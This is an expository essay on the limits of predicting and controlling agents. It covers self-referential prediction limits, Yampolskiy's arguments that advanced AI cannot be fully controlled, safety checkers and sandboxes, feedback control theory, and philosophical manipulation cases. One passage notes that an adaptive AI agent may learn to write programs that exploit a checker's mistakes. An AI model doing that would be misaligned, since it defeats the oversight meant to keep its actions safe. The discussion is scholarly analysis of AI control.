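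A player can defeat a given predictor by calculating, before each round, the probability it gives to each door and choosing a door to which it gives no more than 50 percent. For example, the predictor might use a rule of Laplace's, which estimates the probability of "right" as the number of rights so far plus one, divided by the number of rounds so far plus two. Before the first round this estimate is 1/2, and the player breaks the tie by going left. The estimate falls to 1/3, so the player goes right. It then returns to 2/4, and the player goes left again. The choices alternate forever. Although this pattern is very simple, the predictor never gives the player's actual choice more than a 50 percent chance.

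A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same construction produces a different sequence that defeats that predictor too. Each sequence is computable because the predictor used to construct it is computable. The player doesn't need to receive a forecast or know that a predictor exists, because a program written for some other purpose could happen to produce the same sequence.

In theory, a predictor could meet the first condition by averaging the forecasts of all computable predictors, giving more weight to those that have done well, but no program can compute this average. Sterkenburg shows that the average would do almost as well as any predictor included in it. Its total loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice, would be at most ten bits more than that of a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1,024.

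A controller that knows more about the player does not need a universal learner. Suppose it knows that the player follows one of 1,024 fixed rules. It can then predict each choice by majority vote among the rules that fit all the choices so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the controller makes at most ten mistakes, however long the game lasts.

### Physical predictors with unlimited computing power

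These proofs limit predictors that are computer programs. The physicist David Wolpert found a similar limit that holds however the predictor works. It applies to what he calls inference devices, which are roughly any physical things that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world they belong to. As Brcic and Yampolskiy explain, the idea covers observation, control and inferences about the past as well as prediction. Every such device has some question that it can't answer correctly. One example is the question Ismael puts to the oracle, which is whether its answer will be "no". More computing power wouldn't help, since even a device that could solve the halting problem would get this question wrong.

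Wolpert's limit also applies to pairs of devices. Suppose someone asks device A, "Will B answer yes?" and device B, "Will A answer no?" A is right only if their answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. Two devices that people can set up independently therefore can't both reliably predict each other, although a third device might predict them both. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that Wolpert also found limits on two devices controlling each other.

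Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turn this limit into a design for a laboratory experiment. The design works for any predictor program that always produces its forecast by a deadline. The experiment's controller runs the predictor on a full description of the experiment, including the predictor itself, to forecast which of two detectors a single photon will reach. The controller then adjusts the apparatus so that the photon goes to the other detector, which makes the forecast wrong without relying on quantum randomness.

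The design works only if the forecast can influence the apparatus during the same run. Wani and colleagues therefore propose preventing the experiment's description from affecting the outcome through the predictor. Engineers could still store the description and use it to set up later runs. This barrier is much less restrictive than Popper's one-way membrane, which would have to stop every influence from the predictor. But it also prevents the apparatus from using predictions about the current run to adjust itself.

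### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes four types of control, using a self-driving car as an example. Under explicit control, the car obeys the order "Please stop the car!" immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives to the gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

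Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement gives people both control and safety. If they stay in charge, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the machine decides what is best for them, they are no longer in charge. This doesn't show that control itself is impossible. A car that obeys an order to stop on a highway is under the passenger's control by Dennett's definition, and the danger comes from the passenger's bad order.

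In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider describes another of Yampolskiy's arguments, this one against explicit control. Someone gives an AI the order "Disobey this order." Obeying the order means disobeying it, and vice versa. Haider compares this to Gödel's unprovable statements and takes it to show that explicit control has inherent limits.

But the order "Disobey this order" is ill-formed because it doesn't specify a state for the machine to be in. "Stop the car" does, and anyone can check whether the car has stopped. Dennett's definition of control concerns only states that the agent could be in, so failing to carry out the ill-formed order doesn't count against control. A car could respond to it with an error message and still obey every order to stop, turn or park. The paradox refutes only the claim that a machine could comply with every grammatical command, which an order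 to draw a round square also refutes.

By contrast, the order "Do the opposite of whatever the screen predicts" specifies a definite action as soon as a prediction appears, so an AI can obey it every time, as the box with the lights does.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy offers a short proof that people can't predict everything a superintelligence will do. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

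The proof relies on the claim that anyone who can predict a machine's decisions is as smart as the machine, which is doubtful. Someone with a chess program's code, a pencil and enough years could work out the program's next move by hand without being good at chess. The proof is more convincing if the person has to predict without carrying out the machine's calculations. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can predict outcomes without predicting actions. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would play to win. That may be enough for a controller who cares only about the outcome. Brcic and Yampolskiy's own survey of impossibility results rates the proof that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous, and as holding only "under degenerate conditions".

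### What a reliable checker has to give up

A checker can be right every time it approves a program if it is allowed to reject, or leave undecided, any program it can't verify. Pérez-Acle works out the drawbacks of this approach. In the paper's example, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper lets a program run only if it has evidence that the program follows the rules and a machine can check that evidence in finite time.

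The limits of a checker depend on the rule. If the rule is "never open the safe", running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no checker can approve every program that complies. If the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, no checker can detect every violation, because a request that has waited an hour may still get its answer in the next minute. No checker can approve every program that complies either, because answering one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next. Checkers also fail in both ways when the rule is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret.

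A rule that requires a visible action is easier to check. If a program has to call an audit routine when it receives a particular input, the checker can run the program on that input, and once the call has happened, nothing can undo it. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules in this form when people need a guarantee they can check.

Every checker that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe program that is not much longer than the checker. This program searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Approval would make the program unsafe, so a reliable checker never approves it, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker. Adding the program to the approved list doesn't solve the problem,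 because the checker with the longer list fails to approve another safe program.

A time limit makes the question decidable. To find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour, a controller can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this for every program. If one were, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and, before the hour is up, does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

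Finite memory also makes the question decidable in principle. If a program that receives no new input returns to an earlier state without having opened the safe, it will repeat the same steps forever and never open it. But a program with only 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10^90 different states, so a repeat may take too long to wait for.

Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that hard cases are rare among ordinary programs. About 1.6 percent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs that were four instructions long, but it missed 30 percent of those that were 24 instructions long. Running them for 128 steps missed none at any length. However, seven checkers that did less than run the program for the full time limit were each wrong about a program written to defeat that checker, at all eight time limits tried.

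An adaptive agent may not resemble a random program. If it learns which programs a checker approves, it may start writing programs that exploit the checker's mistakes, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The low error rate on random programs is therefore weak evidence that a quick test would work on such an agent.

Some systems already accept these drawbacks. The eBPF checker admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe, and it rejects some safe ones. The blockchain network Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction can use. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe, so the recipient only has to check the proof.

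A simple checker may reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried a rule that accepts only program models that contain no harmful action, even in parts that never run. The rule accepted 72 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47 percent of those with five.

### Programs that change themselves

A program that rewrites itself may need a new safety proof after every change. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe through a change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour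 has stopped evolving.

This conclusion doesn't hold for a design in which a fixed part controls what the changing part can do. Suppose a learning program can reach a lock only through a short filter that blocks every command to open it, and the program can't alter or bypass the filter. The lock will stay shut whatever the program learns. Gumbau Mezquita says such filters sacrifice generality, and the program does lose the ability to change its own filter, but it can still learn and change its behaviour in every other respect.

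### Proofs about real software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Alfonseca and colleagues considered it unsuitable for containing a superintelligence because it worked only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains. It also used to take experts years of work.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much broader use of the method. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs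 by running software on many generated inputs. The proofs establish that these programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on the specified inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.

The number of possible files of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all, but a proof can cover every permitted input at once. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because Claude needed a proof for each of these programs, not a method that would work for every program. The results weaken the claim that verification is useful only for narrow specialist software. But they apply only to inputs up to a limited size, and the property they establish is narrow, since a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer.

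A proof about code also depends on assumptions about the system that runs it. Anthropic's proofs assume models of the Linux operating system and of a RISC-V processor, a type of computer chip. If a fault makes a real chip behave differently from the model, the guarantee may no longer hold.

Harm is much harder to specify than a crash. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a routine that harms humans, and Pérez-Acle treats opening the safe as a single forbidden operation, but the same instruction can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Suppose the controller proves that its software never sends a command to lock both doors at once. A jammed bolt could still trap the player, or the player could learn to locate the prize by the sound of the locks. Engineers can include these possibilities in the model if they think of them, but the proof won't show which ones they have overlooked.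 If the player is a person, the controller has no code to verify and must rely on observation.

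## The view that feedback can control what it cannot predict

The limits on prediction matter most for a controller that depends on predicting the agent's next action. Cyberneticians and control engineers argue that controllers often don't need such predictions. A thermostat, for example, works without a weather forecast because it responds to a cold room in the same way whether the cause is the wind or a guest who left the door open.

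### Correcting errors

Feedback of this kind can't act until something has gone slightly wrong. If the room's temperature never changed, the thermostat would have nothing to respond to. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, so this response starts only after the blood has cooled a little. But if icy air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood cools.

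Conant and Ashby call the first kind of regulation error-controlled and the second cause-controlled. They hold that error control always leaves some variation in the outcome, while cause control can in principle be perfect. This concedes an advantage to prediction, since responding to cold air before the blood cools amounts to a short-range forecast. How much the remaining variation matters depends on the goal. A thermostat can't hold a room at exactly 20°C, but it may always keep the room between 19°C and 21°C, and if that range is the goal, its control is perfect.

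In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the control theorist William Powers argued that living things work by error correction too. According to his perceptual control theory, people vary their actions to keep what they perceive close to what they want to perceive. A driver on a gusty road can't say in advance how they will turn the wheel from one second to the next, yet the car stays in its lane. The driver controls the car's perceived position by turning the wheel as much as needed to cancel the wind.

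Powers demonstrated this with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table while an experimenter pulls the other end. Whenever the experimenter pulls, the person pulls about as far in the opposite direction. An experimenter who knows the person's goal can therefore make the person's hand trace almost any path, but can't easily move the knot, because the person resists. So a controller who knows an agent's goal may be able to steer its actions while having little power over the goal itself.

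This control lasts only as long as the person cares about the dot. The theory is also easiest to test when the controlled variable is visible, like the position of a knot. It is much harder to find out which perception someone is controlling when they choose a career.

### How many responses a controller needs

A controller can correct a disturbance only if it has a response that counteracts that disturbance. Ashby's law of requisite variety makes this precise. He derived it from a table game described in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper. An opponent picks a row of the table, the controller sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where the row and column meet is the outcome.

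Suppose a dial has nine positions in a circle, and the controller wants the pointer at 1. A disturbance moves the pointer to one of the nine positions, all equally likely. The controller can leave it there, turn it back three places or turn it back six.

| Position after the disturbance | Leave it | Turn back three | Turn back six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
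| 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

No number appears twice in a column, so giving the same response to two disturbances always produces two different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, the controller has to use at least one response for three or more disturbances, so every strategy allows at least three different outcomes. The controller can reach this minimum by leaving the pointer where it is at 1, 2 or 3, turning it back three places from 4, 5 or 6, and turning it back six from 7, 8 or 9. The pointer then always ends at 1, 2 or 3.

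The same result holds in bits. The disturbances have a variety of log2(9), or about 3.17 bits, and the responses have a variety of log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. The uncertainty about the outcome can't be less than the difference, about 1.58 bits. The controller would need nine responses to bring the pointer to 1 every time.

The derivation assumes that no outcome repeats within a column. If the dial had a reset button that sent the pointer to 1 from anywhere, a single response would be enough. A buffer may also absorb part of the disturbance before the controller responds, as thick walls do for a heated room. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, includes this buffering in the formula V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties, in bits, of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that the buffer removes.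 Suppose a spring always pulls the pointer back to 1, 4 or 7, whichever it has just reached or passed. The spring removes 1.58 bits, and the controller's three responses remove the other 1.58, so the pointer always ends at 1.

The controller also has to see which disturbance has occurred. The law sets a minimum on the number of outcomes, and a controller that can't see the dial may leave all nine outcomes possible. The calculation in bits requires equally likely disturbances, but the minimum of three outcomes holds as long as all nine disturbances can occur.

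Finally, the table has to stay the same, which is hard to ensure if the disturbances come from an adaptive agent. A player who discovers a window between the two doors adds a row to the table. The controller then has to find another response or remove the new option, and removing it may threaten the player's autonomy.

### How much a controller needs to know

Ashby's controller detects exactly which disturbance it faces, but real sensors are sometimes wrong. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), worked out how much control a given amount of information makes possible. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. An unseen fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a toss whose result is certain has zero.

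Even a well-informed controller needs actions with reliable effects. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly controllable from a given starting state if the controller has, for every target state, an action that is certain to produce it. They prove that this holds if and only if some way of choosing actions gives every target state some chance of occurring and leaves no uncertainty about the result once the starting state and the chosen action are known.

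A player who always goes to the door with the larger prize meets this condition, because the controller can produce either choice by moving the prize. If the player follows the prize only 95 percent of the time, about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain in each round even with the best placement of the prize. The controller can't remove that uncertainty unless it finds out what causes the lapses. If a system is perfectly controllable and the controller can see the system's state without error, the controller has perfect control.

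Touchette and Lloyd's main result limits what feedback can add:

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without feedback + information about the state

The middle term is the most entropy that the controller could remove with any single action, whatever the initial probabilities of the states, without observing the system first. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

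Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller has to make it 0 using only two actions, flipping it or leaving it alone. Without a sensor, neither action helps, because a random bit is still random after a flip, so the middle term is zero. A perfect sensor gives the controller one bit of information. The controller can then flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the bit always ends up as 0.

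If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time and the controller acts on its readings, the bit ends up as 0 in 90 percent of cases. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log2(0.9) − 0.1 log2(0.1), or about 0.469 bits. The sensor supplies 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information, and the controller removes the same amount of entropy. This is the limit, so no controller with the same sensor and the same two actions could leave less uncertainty.

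A controller can do better by gathering more information. If the bit doesn't change during three readings with independent errors, a controller that acts on the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, which leaves about 0.18 bits of uncertainty. A stronger action would also help. If the controller could set the bit to 0 whatever its value, it wouldn't need a sensor, just as a controller that locks the right-hand door doesn't need to know which door the player prefers.

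A noisy sensor also affects how strongly a controller should respond. Suppose the errors the controller has to correct have three times the variance (average squared size) of the sensor's noise. If the controller corrects the whole measured error each time, the remaining error has the same variance as the noise. If it corrects only three-quarters of the measured error, the remaining variance is a quarter smaller.

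### Controlling chaos

Feedback can even control chaotic systems, which nobody can predict for long. For example, when the player doubles a secret number each round, any error in the controller's measurement doubles too, so the controller would need an extremely precise starting measurement to predict the player far ahead. But if it could measure and nudge the number every round, it could keep the number within a fixed narrow range with far less precise measurements. Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that the controller would need at least one new bit of information per round to offset the doubling.

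They simulated this kind of control with a formula called the logistic map, which multiplies a number x by 1 − x and by a constant r to get the next number. With r at 3.7825, the numbers jump about erratically. If x is about 0.7355, the formula returns the same value, but any small deviation from that value grows. Once the number fell between 0.725 and 0.745, the controller adjusted r slightly in proportion to the number's distance from 0.7355. They switched the controller on at step 50, and it held the number close to 0.7355 until they switched it off at step 150. The erratic jumps resumed at once.

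Controlling the number didn't require a forecast of a hundred steps, but it did require knowing which way a change in r would move it. All feedback depends on this kind of knowledge. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater would make a cold room colder, and a controller with an incomplete model of the system can increase errors instead of reducing them. Feedback therefore replaces a long forecast of the agent's behaviour with a short forecast of its response to the controller's next action. An adaptive agent can make even this short forecast wrong by learning to respond differently.

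### Whether a good regulator must be a model

Conant and Ashby claimed that a controller needs much more than this. They held that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, as the title of their paper states. They concluded that designers of regulators must make models, and that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must model its environment.

In their proof, the system produces events with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds to each event, and the event and response together determine the outcome. The best regulators are those that make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. If one of them sometimes gave the same event two responses that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often, so it wouldn't be one of the best. All of a best regulator's responses to an event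 must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without doing worse.

The simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each event. Conant and Ashby count it as a model because its responses are a function of the system's events. In the dial game, this function is the rule that always brings the pointer to 1, 2 or 3.

The proof supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, and call them "unnecessarily complex". If the dial had two buttons that both left the pointer where it was, a regulator could choose between them at random and do just as well. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore covers only some good regulators.

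Being a "model" in this sense can also require very little. A regulator that pressed the reset button after every disturbance would qualify, even though its response would contain no information about the dial. The probabilities of the events also have to stay fixed or change slowly, but a player who learns from the controller's moves may change them quickly.

A related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances must contain a model of the system that produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a version that assumes, among other things, that nothing the controller does affects the source of the disturbances. This assumption is reasonable for the weather but false for a player who responds to the controller's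 prizes.

### What Virgo and colleagues proved

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what counts as having a model. Their environment can respond to the regulator, so it could be an adaptive player. They define a good set, which contains every combined state of the regulator and its environment that counts as success. A regulating set is a nonempty subset of the good set that the combined system never leaves once inside. A regulator is good if such a set exists, though regulation is guaranteed only if the combined system starts inside it.

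Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when the heater is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches 23°C and on when it falls to 21°C. The goal is to stay between 19°C and 25°C. If the heater is on at 21°C, it will still be on at 22°C. It will then be off at 23°C, still off at 22°C, and on again at 21°C. These four states form a regulating set because they all meet the goal and each leads to another state in the set.

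An observer can use this set of four states to interpret the thermostat as having beliefs. In the states where the heater is on, the temperature is 21°C or 22°C, so the observer can treat the thermostat as believing "21°C or 22°C" whenever the heater is on. In the same way, the attributed belief is "22°C or 23°C" when the heater is off. After each new reading, these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, except that the thermostat may lose some detail. For example, a reading of 22°C shows the exact temperature, but if the heater stays on, the attributed belief is still "21°C or 22°C".

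Virgo and colleagues studied systems that follow fixed rules in separate time steps. They proved that such a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The model depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the regulator, what its goal is and which regulating set to use.

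The theorem can cover every good regulator because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without sensing anything or changing its state. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door and its surroundings are in one of the states in the regulating set, but this belief never changes. A detective, by contrast, has to update beliefs with every clue to solve a case. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer has to start by building a model.

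A controller may need to know little about an adaptive agent. To follow the rule of locking the right-hand door after two rights in a row, it only has to count the player's latest run of rights. The situations that can arise under this rule, combined with every possible state of the player's mind, form a regulating set, because the next round stays in the set whatever the player decides. The controller can therefore guarantee its goal without a model of how the player chooses.

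### Steering a population of adaptive agents

A controller may also be able to steer a whole population without knowing what each member will do. Smith and Johnson, in *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents*, simulated 101 agents playing a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide each week whether to go to a bar that may be overcrowded. In each round, the agents choose between two options, and the less popular option wins. Each agent has two strategies for responding to recent results and uses whichever would have done better lately, but sits out if neither has done well enough. Coin tosses settle ties, so even someone who knew every strategy couldn't always predict the next round.

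Smith and Johnson tracked a running total, which changes each round by the number of agents choosing the first option minus the number choosing the second. They calculated the probability of each possible future total and explained the method with two unusual dice. Die A gives −5, +3 or +8 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Die B gives −10, −8 or +3 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The next roll uses die A after a positive result and die B after a negative one. Starting with die A, the most likely totals after two rolls are −2 (27 percent), 6 (25 percent) and 11 (20 percent). These probabilities are exact, although nobody can predict which total will come up.

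For the agents, the same kind of calculation gives a range of totals that the population will very probably stay within. The range doesn't always widen as the forecast extends further, because different paths can converge again.

In one simulation, Smith and Johnson set a barrier at a total of 110, and the corridor ran into it. They then changed the mix of strategies in the population, and the corridor moved away from the barrier. They only needed to know how many agents held each pair of strategies, so they didn't have to follow individual agents.

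Smith and Johnson call this control with minimal knowledge, but the simulated manager knew the rules of the game and how many agents had each pair of strategies, and could replace or reprogram agents at will. The manager of a real market has none of these advantages. The method looks more practical for agents that the controller builds. Smith and Johnson suggest using it on aircraft wings with thousands of small flaps that move independently.

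The simulation also supports a weaker claim than the thermostat does, because the manager relied on a forecast, though only of probabilities, and changed the population once instead of correcting it repeatedly. In a shorter paper, *Evolution Management in a Complex Adaptive System*, Smith and Johnson add that changes that reliably steer the total also make the population less adaptive and less varied. More agents hold two identical strategies, so they can't change their behaviour by switching between them. Part of the manager's success therefore came from making the agents adapt less.

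### Controlling every action

Feedback can reliably control a variable that the controller has chosen, as long as the controller has enough responses and enough information. This may leave the agent's actions almost entirely open. Over ten rounds, the rule against three rights in a row reduces the variety of the player's choices only from ten bits to about nine, and the controller still achieves its goal every time.

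To dictate the whole sequence, the controller has to remove all ten bits. It can do this by locking one door in every round, which requires neither a forecast nor feedback, but then the player has no choice. If the controller can only use prizes, it needs a prize for each door that is certain to make the player choose that door, and it has to know enough about the player's current state to pick the right prize. A player who learns may respond differently to the same prize next time, so the controller has to keep gathering information.

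Feedback can't make up for a mistake in this task. A thermostat can warm a room that was too cold a minute ago, but if the controller's target was for the player to go left in round four and the player went right, nothing the controller does in round five will correct that choice.

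## The view that complete control destroys autonomy

Locked doors leave the player nothing to decide. But a controller could also fix every choice by offering prizes or changing what the player wants. It could also have the power to do these things and never use it. Anyone who thinks complete control always destroys autonomy has to explain how it does so in these cases too.

### Whether anything is left to decide

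One argument for this view relies on counting the player's possible actions. If the controller's command determines the player's sequence of choices, someone who knows the command has no uncertainty about what the player will do. The variety of the player's actions, given the command, therefore falls from ten bits to zero. On this argument, the player has nothing left to decide and so doesn't govern itself.

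A woman who always keeps her promises has promised to meet a friend at eight, so anyone who knows about the promise can predict where she will be. Given the promise, her conduct also has zero bits of variety. But she chose to make the promise, and she turns up because she thinks people should keep their word, so her reliability is a sign that she governs herself well.

The argument from variety depends only on how well the command predicts the action, so it doesn't distinguish a player who keeps a promise from one who faces locked doors. For example, two players might each follow a card with ten instructions, each naming one of two doors. One follows the card because she promised to, and the other because its author locks the other door every time. Both have zero bits of variety left.

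A defender of the argument could answer that the promise-keeper isn't under perfect control. Her friends can't make her promise whatever they like. She would refuse, for example, to promise to burn down a house. A perfect controller could get her to do anything she is capable of, including the things she has most reason to avoid. Her own reasons would then seem to make no difference.

Whether the player's preferences affect the outcome depends on how the controller works. If the player prefers the left door by 2 points, the controller can get them to go right by adding 3 points to the right-hand prize. If the player prefers left by 20 points, the controller has to add 21. Either way, the player compares the two doors and takes the better one. But the controller offsets whatever preference the player started with, so the player always goes right, much as a thermostat keeps a room at the same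 temperature in any weather. The player's preferences explain each choice, yet different preferences would have changed only how many points the controller had to add.

Counting bits can't tell us whether this player is autonomous. The player can count as autonomous under accounts that require only that a choice fit the player's own point of view, or only that it respond to good reasons. The case is harder for these accounts when the controller changes the player's preferences.

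### Professor Plum and Ernie

Philosophers developed the best-known cases of this kind to argue about determinism. Compatibilists think that people in a deterministic world can have free will and moral responsibility, and incompatibilists think they can't. Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In all four, Plum meets the conditions for freedom that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character and not from an irresistible desire, and he wants to have the desire he acts on. He would have chosen differently if his reasons had been sufficiently different, and he can usually regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises the cases:

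1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by a kind of radio, directly producing his every state from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, and in his circumstances this makes the killing inevitable.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in the same way when he was too young to prevent it.
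4. Plum is an ordinary person with a normal upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects readers to think that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determined his decision in every case.

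In Alfred Mele's case, the only interference comes at the very beginning. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out how to build a zygote that will grow into someone who brings the event about. She creates this zygote in a woman, and it grows into Ernie, a healthy man with excellent self-control, who thirty years later deliberates rationally and does what Diana planned. The premises of Mele's "zygote argument" are that Ernie is not free or responsible because of how Diana made him, and that his origin doesn't differ significantly from that of anyone else in a deterministic universe. Its conclusion is that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele himself is undecided about whether Ernie is free.

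Diana's method is open-loop control, and it depends entirely on a thirty-year forecast. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* reports an objection by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who argue that manipulation arguments need a manipulator who can predict the agent perfectly, and that Diana couldn't do this even in a deterministic world. Ismael's account of embedded predictors supports them if Diana lives inside the universe, but not if she watches it from outside. However, the cases may not need perfect prediction. We can add a tiny chance that the victim will faint before deciding. If the victim doesn't faint and performs the act, the manipulation still seems to excuse the victim just as much.

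Pereboom's conclusion gives little support to the view that control destroys autonomy. If he is right, Plum lacks the relevant freedom in Case 4, where nobody controls him. The neuroscientists in Case 1 therefore don't take away any freedom he would otherwise have had in a deterministic world. Someone who blames the controller for Plum's lack of freedom has to find a relevant difference between Case 1 and Case 4, and Pereboom says there is none.

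The cases are also about responsibility, which may not require autonomy. According to De Marco and Cyr, the compatibilist John Martin Fischer has suggested that people who excuse a manipulated agent have really noticed that the agent lacks autonomy. On this view, Plum could be responsible for the murder without being autonomous.

### What a manipulated agent might lack

Philosophers who give what Michael McKenna calls a "soft-line" reply to these arguments accept that the manipulated agent isn't responsible but say that ordinary agents have something this agent lacks.

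Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, finds a conflict in the description of Case 1. The neuroscientists directly produce Plum's every state, but Plum is also supposed to regulate his own behaviour. If Plum controls his own states, the neuroscientists can't interfere with that control, and there is no obvious reason to excuse him. If the neuroscientists control his states, Plum doesn't regulate himself, so he fails the compatibilists' conditions and the case poses no problem for them. This is a better version of the argument from variety, because it depends on what produces Plum's states, not just on whether someone could predict them.

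Demetriou's dilemma works less well against a later version of Case 1, in which the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. Pressing it makes him more selfish, and they know that he will then decide to kill White, which he wouldn't have done otherwise. Plum's own reasoning then produces the decision, so he and the neuroscientists no longer compete to control each state.

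Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that in Case 1 Plum doesn't even act intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the agent's mental states have to cause it in the right way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and decides to produce the nerve signals needed to carry them out. The person's body does what the person intended, but only because the neurophysiologist chose to make it happen. Buckareff holds that Case 1 has the same structure, since Plum's decision depends on what other agents intend, and that ordinary deterministic causation lacks this structure.

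This argument fits moment-by-moment control well. It is less convincing when the neuroscientists only press a button before Plum begins to reason, because his reasoning then leads to his decision without further intervention. Buckareff also limits the argument to direct manipulation, so it doesn't apply to Diana.

McKenna thinks soft-line replies only postpone the problem. Whenever a compatibilist names something the manipulated agent lacks, an incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that the manipulators supply it. To prevent this, the compatibilist would need a principled reason why nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free action, and McKenna doesn't see one.

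### Whether Plum might be responsible after all

McKenna prefers a "hard-line" reply, which refuses to accept that the manipulated agent isn't responsible. He starts with Case 4, where Plum is as complex as anyone else and can feel remorse, guilt and gratitude. A fair-minded person who is undecided about determinism should also be undecided about whether this Plum is responsible. If, as Pereboom says, the four cases don't differ in any relevant way, the same person should be undecided about Case 1. McKenna concludes that Pereboom can't take it for granted that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, though he doesn't claim to have shown that Plum is.

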